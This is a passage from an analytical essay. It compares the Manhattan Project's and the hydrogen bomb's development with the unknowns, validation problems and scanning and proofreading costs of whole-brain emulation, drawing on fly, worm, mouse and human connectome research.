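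The project funded rival methods of enriching uranium in parallel, which helped in a way its planners hadn't expected. Neither of the main separation plants could make enough bomb-grade uranium alone. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer, who by then directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, told Groves about a fourth process that the Navy had been developing separately. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but that was enough to give the other plants a better starting material. Engineers eventually ran the methods in series, each on the range of enrichment where it worked best.

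The same haste kept the project from developing a more efficient way to enrich uranium. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work using engineering that already existed, and Ord estimates they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. He thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. A program can fund several methods at once and still give the best one too little time.

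### The plutonium surprise of 1944

Los Alamos had planned to use the same simple mechanism, the gun design, for both uranium and plutonium. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group there began to test the first plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor. It gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples physicists had made in cyclotrons. Some of the plutonium in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron and becomes a heavier isotope, plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously. Removing it was impractical, and the gun would have brought the plutonium together so slowly that stray neutrons would have started the reaction early and the bomb would have fizzled.

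In July Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun. In August he reorganized the laboratory around a much harder method, implosion, and created two new divisions to develop it. By then DuPont had nearly finished the first of the plutonium reactors at Hanford. If implosion had failed, the project would have spent about a fifth of its budget on plutonium that nobody could use in a bomb during the war.

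This episode is the strongest evidence against calling the physics settled. The project survived partly because the problem with plutonium did not affect the uranium bomb, which used a different material made in a different way. A few people at Los Alamos had also been working on implosion since 1943, so Oppenheimer could expand an existing effort. Ord speculates that if physicists had foreseen the problem earlier, they might have judged implosion too difficult and given up on plutonium altogether, even though it turned out to be the cheaper route.

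That September, the first reactor at Hanford unexpectedly lost power within a day of starting up because xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing its neutrons. DuPont's cautious engineers had given the reactor 2,004 fuel channels, although the physicists had asked for about 1,500. Filling the extra channels provided enough neutrons to overcome the xenon.

Both surprises concerned one component of a scheme that was otherwise sound, and the project could pay to get around them.

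### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Oppenheimer's group of theorists at Berkeley reported in 1942 that a fusion explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, might be possible, and the government authorized basic research at once. The physicist Edward Teller worked at Los Alamos throughout the war on the Super, a plan to ignite a mass of deuterium with a fission bomb. A conference at the laboratory in April 1946 concluded that such a weapon could probably be built, although the calculations were incomplete.

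After the Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949, Teller and others pressed for an all-out program to build a hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer opposed it that October, mainly on moral and strategic grounds, but estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. President Truman overruled the advisers on January 31, 1950, and publicly ordered the work to continue.

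In early 1950, the Los Alamos mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett worked through the ignition problem by hand and found that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Tritium is another heavy form of hydrogen, and the government could make it in quantity only by giving up plutonium production in its reactors. Ulam and Fermi then studied what would happen after ignition and found that the burning would probably die out. John von Neumann's group got similarly discouraging results using one of the first electronic computers. Within a year of the president's order, these calculations had nearly ruled out the program's only concept.

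In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach to the hydrogen bomb. Ulam reached his part while thinking about how to improve fission bombs. At a meeting in Princeton that June, scientists who had doubted the program, including Oppenheimer, agreed that the new idea looked right. The United States tested it at full scale in the Pacific on November 1, 1952, with a yield equivalent to about ten million tons of TNT.

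| | Fission bomb | Hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Concept that later worked | 1940–41 | early 1951 |
| President's order for full effort | December 1942 | January 1950 |
| Full test | July 1945 | November 1952 |

Roosevelt ordered the fission bomb at least a year after physicists had a workable concept for it, while Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb about a year before they had one. Once physicists had the concept, the hydrogen bomb took about 20 months, less time than the fission bomb took from Roosevelt's order to its test.

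Urgency and money did accomplish some things in that first year. Los Alamos went onto a six-day week and hired more people. The government began planning new reactors in South Carolina, partly to make tritium for the Super. The laboratory prepared a test that showed, in May 1951, that a fission explosion could ignite a small amount of fusion fuel. The year's most useful result was the finding that the Super wouldn't work. Truman's order contributed to it by making the calculations urgent, and people who know that an approach has failed are more likely to look for another.

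The participants disagreed about whether more effort would have produced the idea sooner. Teller testified in 1954 that if the laboratory had gone to work in 1945, it could have had the weapon about four years earlier. He thought the program had lacked people and support. *Comments on the History of the H-Bomb*, an essay written the same year by Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, argued that the computers needed to test the Super properly didn't exist in 1946, and that Teller had led the country into a large program on calculations he must have known were incomplete. Bethe found the new concept about as surprising as physicists had found fission in 1939.

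Both may be partly right. Putting more people on a problem probably improves the chance that one of them will solve it, and Ulam and Teller were at Los Alamos thinking about bombs because the government was paying for it. But Teller had worked on fusion for nine years with some of the best physicists in the world, and a fourfold increase in staff wouldn't obviously have made the idea come four times as fast. Ord divides what went into the atomic bomb into "grind", the steady progress that comes from money and ordinary labor, and "insight", the sudden progress made by very talented people. Scientific work took only a small part of the Manhattan Project's budget. A larger budget would have bought more grind, but Ord argues that no country could have greatly increased its supply of leading scientists during the war.

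France tested a fission bomb in 1960 but a hydrogen bomb only in 1968, although President de Gaulle pressed hard for one and the French knew that other countries had succeeded. French scientists spent much of that time looking for the right concept. China went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in only three years, from 1964 to 1967, so it is hard to predict how long an insight will take, even when everyone knows that an answer exists.

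### What "settled science" has to mean

The Manhattan Project did not start from settled science, if that means nothing important remained unknown. When planning for production began in 1942, nobody had sustained a chain reaction or made a working diffusion barrier, and the plan for the plutonium bomb contained a fatal error. The hydrogen bomb program, by contrast, had an excellent understanding of nuclear physics in general. So the difference between the two programs must lie in the kind of unknowns that remained.

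Scientists in the fission program could name what they didn't know. Smyth lists the questions that guided the work in 1940: whether a chain reaction could occur, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether industry could supply enough material of the required purity. Plutonium later changed the list, but physicists could describe what an answer to each question would look like.

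Physicists could also measure their progress before they succeeded. Fermi's *k* rose from 0.87 toward 1, Lawrence's output rose from almost nothing to micrograms, and Groves's advisers could use each new measurement to help judge whether to continue. This mattered especially because, as Smyth notes, Los Alamos couldn't test a bomb on a small scale, so the designers had to rely on theory and on measurements of the parts. Measurements also revealed a problem with plutonium in time to act on it.

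The unknowns were separate enough for different groups to work on them at once. A failure in the diffusion barrier did not affect the magnets used for electromagnetic separation, and neither affected the chemistry of plutonium. Extra funding can speed up a project when its problems are separate in this way. When several teams all need the same missing idea, funding five of them instead of one improves the chance of finding it by an unknown amount.

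The Super met some of these conditions in 1950. It posed a clear question, whether burning deuterium would sustain itself, and mathematicians could calculate the answer. Once they found that it would not, the remaining question was whether some other arrangement would work, and no measurement could show how close anyone was to thinking of one. The advisers' better-than-even odds in 1949 are a reason for caution, because even the experts most skeptical of the program overrated its existing concept. They based their confidence on unfinished calculations.

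A government considering a crash program should therefore ask for a concept that has survived detailed calculation or experiment, not just expert agreement that the goal is possible. It should also ask for a list of the remaining unknowns, with a way to measure each and a team that could start on it now. It should expect the list to be incomplete, and keep spare capacity and a second route, as the Manhattan Project did. If an item on the list requires an idea that nobody has had yet, the government should pay for research on that item first and delay building factories until someone has the idea.

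## What is not yet known about copying a brain

Brain emulation meets about half of the standard that separated the fission bomb from the hydrogen bomb. Neuroscientists can list much of what they don't know, as physicists could in 1940. But nobody has yet recorded, mapped and modeled an animal's brain and produced a working copy, so the concept hasn't been fully tested. Several of the unknowns also lack a measurement like Fermi's *k* to show how close anyone is to an answer.

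According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers working on any animal don't know which biological details a model needs, how to work out what a neuron does from its structure, or how to judge whether an emulation is faithful. The usual way of mapping a brain also can't reveal the rules by which the brain changes as it learns.

### Three open questions

Nobody knows which details of a real brain a faithful model can leave out. The simplest models contain only neurons, connections and a strength for each connection. Real brains also have gap junctions, which join some neurons directly so that current flows between them without a chemical signal. Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread through the tissue and change the responses of many neurons at once. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may matter too, and so may the particular proteins at each synapse.

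Neuroscientists don't yet know which quantities belong in the equations, and therefore what a scan has to capture. In 1941 physicists had a poor value for one important constant, but they knew which constant it was. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers can't go back for a protein they forgot to label. To find out which quantities matter, Zanichelli and colleagues want to start with small animals and collect every kind of data from the same individuals. Modelers could then remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the model stops matching the animal.

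Technicians can spend years photographing a dead brain, but recording from a living one is much harder. Researchers have recorded about half the neurons of a worm at once, about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, and about a million neurons in a mouse, or roughly 1 percent of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep coverage of mammalian brains low for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their shapes, connections and molecules, using a method learned on animals for which both structural data and recordings exist.

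Recordings alone often don't determine a model's parameters. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together. The wiring shows that A connects to B, and that a third, unrecorded neuron, C, connects to both. The recording could be explained by a strong synapse from A to B, or by a weak one if C drives both neurons. To tell which is right, an experimenter has to activate A alone and watch B. Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, allows this in small animals, but doing so throughout a mammal's brain is far harder.

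Researchers also haven't agreed on how to test whether an emulation has succeeded. The field's first standard benchmarks measure how well a model predicts upcoming neural activity from earlier recordings and the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover behavior in a body and responses to deliberate interference, since a model can predict undisturbed activity for the wrong reasons. Their own grading scales don't settle the matter, because a model could contain all the right parts and still behave unlike the animal. A perfect match can't be the standard, because animals of the same species differ and a single animal behaves differently from day to day.

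### Why a scan can't show how a brain learns

Update rules describe how synapses and neurons change with experience, over seconds to weeks. Suppose a scan shows that a synapse had a strength of 0.5 when the animal died. Under one possible rule, the synapse strengthens by 10 percent whenever the neurons on both sides fire within a few hundredths of a second of each other. Under another, it weakens by 10 percent whenever the sending neuron fires while dopamine is present. The scan would be the same under either rule, but after five triggering events the strength would be about 0.81 under the first and 0.30 under the second.

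A scan records the strength of a synapse at one moment, if it records strength at all. An update rule describes how activity changes that strength, so finding the rule takes at least two measurements of a living synapse and a record of what happened in between. Researchers could scan groups of animals at different stages of learning and compare the averages, which might show the direction of change, but they could hardly do this with people.

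The molecules in fixed tissue could also help identify learning rules. If experiments on living animals showed that synapses with a certain set of receptors always follow a certain rule, then a scan that labeled those receptors would indicate the rule. But this again requires inferring function from structure, and the recordings must last as long as the learning does. Today's whole-brain recordings usually last minutes to hours. The brain might use only a few rules, each shared by a large class of synapses, which would make the task easier, but nobody has shown that it does.

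### The worm

Since the first wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons appeared in 1986, biologists have made about ten complete connectomes, covering both sexes and five stages of development. Researchers have used this work to build models that reproduce particular behaviors in a simulated body, but none has been accepted as an emulation.

The worm's brain is so small that neither the cost of mapping it nor a lack of computing power can explain this. A better explanation is that the wiring diagram leaves out too much. It poorly predicted the results of experiments that tracked how activity spreads through the worm's neurons. One likely reason is that the neurons also signal through chemicals released outside synapses, which the diagram doesn't show.

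Still, researchers have not made a concentrated effort to emulate the worm throughout the four decades since its connectome was published in 1986. Methods for recording a large share of its neurons, and for activating chosen ones, came much later. Testing how each neuron affects every other would involve 302 × 301 ordered pairs, or about 91,000, and researchers have proposed doing something like it. The worm is good evidence that a connectome isn't enough for emulation, but weaker evidence that emulating the worm is infeasible.

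### The fly

Fruit flies provide the best test of how much a connectome can do. In 2024 a consortium published a map of one adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a working model with very few assumptions. They treated all 127,400 neurons in the model as identical. Each rests at −52 millivolts, adds up the signals that reach it, leaks charge, and fires if it reaches −45 millivolts. Software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

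The team adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and took the others from earlier work on flies. Their equations imply that about 160 excitatory synapses must signal at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, as it does when a hungry fly finds sugar. MN9 became active in every run with the real connection strengths, and in one of 100 runs when the researchers shuffled the strengths at random.

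Researchers used a model of the fly's brain to predict which of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region would make the proboscis extend when activated, then tested each type by activating it with light in living flies. The model picked out 11 types, of which 10 made the proboscis extend, and missed four others that also did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92, because only 14 types made the proboscis extend.

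Other predictions were more surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding but couldn't stop it completely if the sugar was strong, and the same was true in living flies. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 percent held, or 84 percent without the test of 106 types.

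The model's wrong predictions can also show researchers which missing details to measure next. Several involved neurons that inhibit others. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so inhibiting one that has no other input does nothing, whereas many real neurons are active all the time. The model also wrongly predicted that a neuron called Usnea does not matter for feeding. When the team blocked a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons use as signals), the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

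In a 2026 preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied the same equations and settings to a different fly. Their model has 172,433 neurons and uses a newer map from *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), which joins an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. They chose 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. Seven pathways passed, four failed, and the other four worked only with help or gave a result that didn't match the criterion.

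One of those four was part of the fly's escape reflex, in which a large neuron called the giant fiber triggers a jump. The signal stopped at the last step because gap junctions carry it in the real fly and the map shows only chemical synapses. It got through when the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. They also found that a pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of the target neuron's incoming synapses. This is a small example of a rule for predicting function from structure, though the 2 percent figure depends on the synapse strength that the model assumes.

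The model was less accurate about smell. In a living fly, an odor activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, which help store memories of odors. In the model, each of the two odors tested activated 68 percent of them, and they were mostly the same cells for both. Reducing one class of synapse to 15 percent of its assumed strength brought the model close to the real range. The researchers knew the model needed this correction only because others had recorded neural activity in living flies.

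Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body, which reached 95 percent of the odor sources in a set of obstacle courses. With a control network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, the body reached 18 percent, so the real wiring mattered. But the researchers had written the rule for steering by smell themselves, and the network mainly determined whether the body approached or avoided the odor.

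They then tried to teach the model. Experiments on living flies had shown that dopamine weakens certain synapses from the Kenyon cells, so the researchers added this rule. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of an odor. After they had received the odor together with a dopamine signal that stood for punishment, none did. But with the uncorrected wiring, the flies also avoided the odor after receiving the punishment alone, so they hadn't learned to associate the two. With the 15 percent correction, only the flies that had received both together avoided the odor. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a whole-brain model that learns as its animal does, and neither the rule nor the correction came from the connectome.

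### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to groom itself and eats. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed that this closed the loop from perception to action "for the first time in a whole-brain emulation", as quoted in ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026). The company's technical post a few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It described the fly as an integration of published components, and made it possible to separate what scientists had measured from what engineers had added:

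| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measurements of one fly's brain |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Software predictions from images |
| Strength of a synapse | One adjusted number for the whole brain |
| Firing threshold and timing | The same values for every neuron, from earlier fly research |
| Vision | A separate published model, with little effect so far on behavior |
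| Link from brain to body | A few neurons, whose effects on movement engineers chose by hand |
| Walking | Controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used a handful of them to control turning, speed and grooming, and compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals. This is a reasonable way to get a virtual fly moving, but the brain model's output only selected among movements that other software could already produce.

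*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that realistic walking proves little about the accuracy of a brain model. The researchers connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained a small artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly body then walked realistically. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggested in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine it was fair to say that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

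Press reports about Eon's fly also repeated accuracy figures of 91 and 95 percent. The Russian science newspaper trv-science.ru traced the 91 percent figure to the 164 predictions in the 2024 paper, which concerned only feeding and grooming. It found the 95 percent figure in Eon's announcements but not in the paper. The newspaper also noted that, as of mid-October 2026, Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper about the combined system. Answering Turaga's criticism would require a comparison with a scrambled network in the same body. Minnick and colleagues made that comparison for their own model, and it is better evidence than Eon's video that a fly's wiring explains some of its behavior.

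### The mouse and the human

The best mouse data comes from MICrONS, whose main results appeared in 2025. The project mapped a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain's volume, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers had filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that tissue while the mouse was alive and watching videos, so they can compare a neuron's activity with its connections. Zanichelli and colleagues call data that combines structure and function in one animal exceptionally rare.

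Existing models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, points to a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of visual cortex. Because no complete map of the connections exists, models like this usually fill them in from statistics about cell types. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an AI model that predicts how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. It was trained on large recordings of their activity, without using a map of the wiring. Under the definitions used by Zanichelli and colleagues, this is a simulation. It may be very useful for choosing experiments, but its success doesn't show that anyone could build a working model from a dead brain.

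The largest human sample at this level of detail is also about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. It came from the temporal cortex of a patient undergoing surgery for epilepsy. Researchers have identified about 16,000 neurons in it and fully proofread 104. They have no matching recording of the neurons' activity.

Most models of whole human brains, including the Fudan model, take their wiring from MRI scans. Researchers who build them say, in an article that MedBound Times republished, that most "brain twins" match a person barely better than they would if built with a random stranger's wiring diagram. If that is right, these models capture what human brains have in common but miss most of what an emulation of a particular person would need.

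### Whether the problem is only a lack of data

An optimist could attribute all these failures to missing data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe existing models as "severely data-constrained" and treat this as a more fundamental limitation than hardware. The fly models went wrong where the map lacked gap junctions, neuropeptides or accurate synapse strengths, and human models lack nearly all the data they need. On this view, emulation mainly requires collecting more data, which a government can pay for. Schons once found emulation absurd, but changed his mind partly because of new mapping methods, such as protein barcodes that give each neuron a distinct color. The Allen Institute reports estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish and fly could arrive in three to eight years.

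The case for emulating small animals is strong because researchers can already measure most of what they think they need in them, and when a model fails they can go back to living animals of the same kind to find out why. But nobody knows how to collect some of the data needed for a mammal. More microscopes would produce more wiring diagrams, but not a recording of nearly every neuron that is fast enough to capture single spikes, which no one has achieved in any animal, or a record of how synapses change over weeks.

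Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, also disagrees that data is the only obstacle. It considers living brains still hard to record, but argues that structural mapping has advanced so much that building and validating models from the data is now also a bottleneck. The fly is partial evidence for this view. Its map existed before anyone knew that one class of synapse needed to be about seven times weaker, and a more complete map of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it.

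Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues, in a 2026 review for *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* called *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, propose rating a brain model by the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it, and by whether researchers can update them, instead of by its number of neurons. According to the university's summary, *How close are we to building a digital copy*, they conclude that mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means. They recommend combining detailed maps of small regions with statistics about cell types and an MRI scan of the whole brain.

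Zhang and colleagues agree with the optimists that measurement is the main limit, but they expect to work within that limit for a long time. Their compromise could produce a valuable medical model but not an emulation of a person, because a person's memories probably depend on particular synapses, and statistics would supply only typical ones. The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that the review classes today's human models as partial counterparts. The review is about twins of living people, which need fresh measurements as the person changes. An emulation made from a dead brain can't get fresh measurements, so it needs the update rules to change correctly on its own.

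Stanford University's new Digital Brain Project illustrates what more data can and can't do. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on it. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the first volunteers will watch and describe audiovisual scenes, among other tasks. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields. If a cubic millimeter of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, even a scan with one-millimeter resolution averages over thousands of them.

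The magazine also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or scientifically useful. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) found neuroscientists divided over whether models that predict brain responses will help them understand how brains work. Stanford aims to build a predictive model, so it would be unfair to fault the project for not being an emulation. But even if it succeeded completely, it would produce a simulation, and the questions about synapses and update rules would remain unanswered.

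### What would count as emulation's chain reaction

Fermi's pile proved in 1942 that a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself. The nearest equivalent for emulation would be a validated emulation of one small animal that learns. Researchers would record the animal as it behaved and as they switched some of its neurons on and off, and withhold some of these recordings from the modelers. They would teach the animal something, such as avoiding an odor, and then scan its brain. The emulation would have to remember the lesson without anyone adding it by hand, and predict the withheld recordings.

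The emulation would also have to learn something new. The original animal would be dead, so researchers could compare the emulation's learning only with that of the animal's living relatives. They would also need to test a model with scrambled wiring and one built from an animal that never had the lesson. If these models did just as well, the emulation's success would have had nothing to do with the individual brain.

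Such a test could give a number comparable to *k*: the ratio *d*/*s*, where *d* is the average difference between the emulation's behavior and the original's in the unseen recordings, and *s* is the average difference between the original and a sibling raised in the same way. A ratio below 1 means the emulation has captured something about that particular animal, while a ratio above 1 means the sibling is a better copy. A government could watch the ratio fall as models improved, much as Groves's advisers watched *k* rise. The trained flies of Minnick and colleagues can't provide this number, because the map came from a fly whose behavior nobody recorded for the purpose.

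Success in a fly would show less about people than Fermi's pile showed about the reactors at Hanford. Neutrons behaved the same way in the pile and at Hanford, but human neurons may not behave like a fly's. Researchers also can't fully record a mammal's brain. So besides a working fly emulation, a program for human emulation would need a method of predicting what mammalian neurons do from their structure alone.

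Researchers could make a first attempt at predicting neural activity from a scan using MICrONS, which has both the wiring and the activity of many of the same neurons. They could develop a method on part of the tissue, then use it to predict neural activity in another mouse from a scan, without seeing the recordings. If the predictions were good, a government would have a reason to map a whole mouse brain as a step toward emulation. If they were poor, a whole-brain map would still be useful to neuroscientists, but nobody would know how to turn it into a working emulation.

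## Which parts of brain emulation a large budget could speed up

Mapping a whole mouse brain is mostly parallel work, so a government could speed it up by buying more microscopes and hiring more people. Money would do much less to settle whether the map is enough to build a working model. That work is mostly serial, because researchers have to see how one model fails before they know what to measure next.

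If the serial steps take *S* years and the parallel work takes *P* machine-years, a program with *n* machines takes about *S* + *P*/*n* years. A larger budget raises *n* but has little effect on *S*. The value of a crash program for emulation therefore depends on how much of the work is parallel and whether anyone can afford enough machines to do that part quickly.

### Scanning the tissue

Scanning can be done almost entirely in parallel, since many microscopes can photograph different pieces of the same dead brain at once. A convenient unit of scanning work is the microscope-year, or what one microscope does in a year of continuous running.

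Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the best electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. If each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is 10 nanometers on a side, a cubic millimeter contains 10^15 voxels and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters contains 5 × 10^17. Twenty microscopes that each record 200 million voxels a second would take 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or just under four years, for a total of about 80 microscope-years.

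The imaging speed is the weakest part of this estimate. The same microscopes reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million once stops and sample changes are counted. The estimate uses 200 million. At 100 million, the mouse brain would take 160 microscope-years. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the imaging time for the cubic millimeter of human cortex as 326 days, or about 67 million voxels a second if one microscope did the work.

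A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, 2,400 times a mouse brain's, so imaging it would take about 192,000 microscope-years. The 2026 memo that estimated the cost of running an emulation rounds this to 190,000. Many of the memo's figures, which it calls rough, were worked out with the help of an AI model, so they need checking.

The memo's author looks for savings in expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. In the best published demonstration, a standard microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimeters a year, and a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Faster microscopes, which light up a thin sheet of tissue and photograph it all at once, record voxels about 56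 times as fast, which would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

This is a twelvefold improvement on the electron microscope. The fast light microscope would record nearly a billion voxels a second, about five times the electron microscope's sustained rate, and each voxel would cover about 2.4 times the volume because the light microscope samples depth more coarsely.

The table uses the $4 million price for an electron microscope from *Comparative prospects* and $250,000 for a fast light microscope, the top of the memo's range. It leaves out maintenance, which for an electron microscope costs about as much over three to five years as the microscope itself.

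| Scan | Microscope-years | Purchase cost, five-year scan | Purchase cost, one-year scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, electron | 80 | $64 million | $320 million |
| Human, electron | 192,000 | $154 billion | $768 billion |
| Human, fast light | 16,000 | $0.8 billion | $4 billion |

Scanning a brain in one year costs five times as much as scanning it in five, because the program has to buy five times as many machines and might have no use for them afterward. Crash programs usually cost more for this reason. No government could afford a one-year scan of a human brain with electron microscopes, but with fast light microscopes the scan would cost less than a fifth of what the Manhattan Project did.

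The 16,000 figure assumes that the fast microscopes would keep their speed on tissue swollen enough to show synapses, which nobody has demonstrated. So far they have worked at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. The figure also assumes that they run without stopping. If they lost as much time to sample changes as electron microscopes do, many times more of them would be needed. Slow microscopes would take far too long to image a human brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* calculates that $100 million would buy 400 microscopes at $250,000 each, and that 400 of one slow type would need 3.75 years for a mouse brain and about 9,000 years for a human brain.

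### The staff and equipment for a one-year scan

The memo's plan for a one-year scan divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter. Technicians embed each block in gel, soften it with chemicals, swell it twice, stain it with antibodies and mount it on a microscope. This takes about an hour and a half of hands-on work per block, or two and a half hours with several rounds of staining. All the blocks together would take 1.8 to 3 million hours, or 1,000 to 1,700 people working full time for a year. Building the microscopes would take another 500 to 2,000 people, so the whole workforce would be at most 3 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

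Two of the memo's steps contain mistakes, though neither changes the number of microscopes. A one-millimeter block that swells sixteenfold is 16 millimeters on a side, not the 16 centimeters the memo gives. The 6,500 blocks in process at a time would therefore fill about 27 liters, rather than the 25 to 30 cubic meters the memo calculates, and the whole brain, fully swollen, would fill only about five cubic meters. The plan also allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but the published demonstration took that long to image a piece a thousand times smaller. Sixteen thousand microscopes working through 1.2 million blocks in a year have about 117 hours for each. Imaging would therefore take about five days per block, roughly doubling the four to five days the plan allows for all the steps together.

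A more serious doubt is whether the method works on blocks a millimeter thick. Published protocols for expansion usually start with slices 50 to 70 micrometers thick, because chemicals take time to soak through tissue. If the blocks had to be cut that thin, each would become 14 to 20 slices, and the labor could grow by a similar factor unless robots handled the slices or the slices were much wider.

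The microscopes would have to be built first. Companies make only a few hundred research microscopes of this general type a year, so making 16,000 would take decades at the present rate. A government could pay for new factories, much as the Manhattan Project paid for its plants at Oak Ridge. Some of the chemistry can't be hurried, and by the memo's estimate it would take at least several weeks however many technicians there are.

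A large budget could also pay for storing the images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of raw data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The world's total storage capacity in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. But software can already compress such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the data to about 20 exabytes. Storing that would cost around $5 billion a year at commercial cloud prices and much less on the program's own disks.

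### Tracing and proofreading

Tracing the neurons and proofreading the result can also be done in parallel, but until recently they cost far more than the scan. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The imaging figure roughly matches the prices above, since twenty electron microscopes would cost $80 million to buy and about as much again to maintain.

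The cost of proofreading is harder to estimate. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labor at about 100,000 person-years, or about three hours for each of 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report 40 hours just for the nearby branches of a large cortical neuron, so most neurons would have to be much easier for Wellcome's average to hold. The cost also depends heavily on wages. A total of $7–21 billion implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, but at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, the same labor would cost about $2 billion. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts the Wellcome estimate as $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which exceeds the total he gives beside it.

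A determined government could still hire 100,000 proofreaders, fewer people than the Manhattan Project had in 1944. Once trained, they could finish a mouse brain in about a year. The government couldn't do the same for a human brain. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years, which is close to a year's work by the entire American workforce.

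Better software has changed this more than any budget could. In 2025 Google released a system called PATHFINDER, which first proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons and then uses a second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, to reject shapes that no real neuron has. Its developers reported an 84-fold gain in proofreading speed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the result came from a preprint and from high-quality images, and that it would transform the economics if it held up on other data. Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic micrometers an hour. If that means an hour of human work, the labor falls like this:

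| Brain | Older methods (person-years) | At PATHFINDER's reported speed (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| Human | 150 million | 8.9 million |

At $10 an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would then cost about $75 million, less than imaging it. Proofreading a human brain would cost about $180 billion, so the software needs to improve roughly another hundredfold before that becomes affordable.

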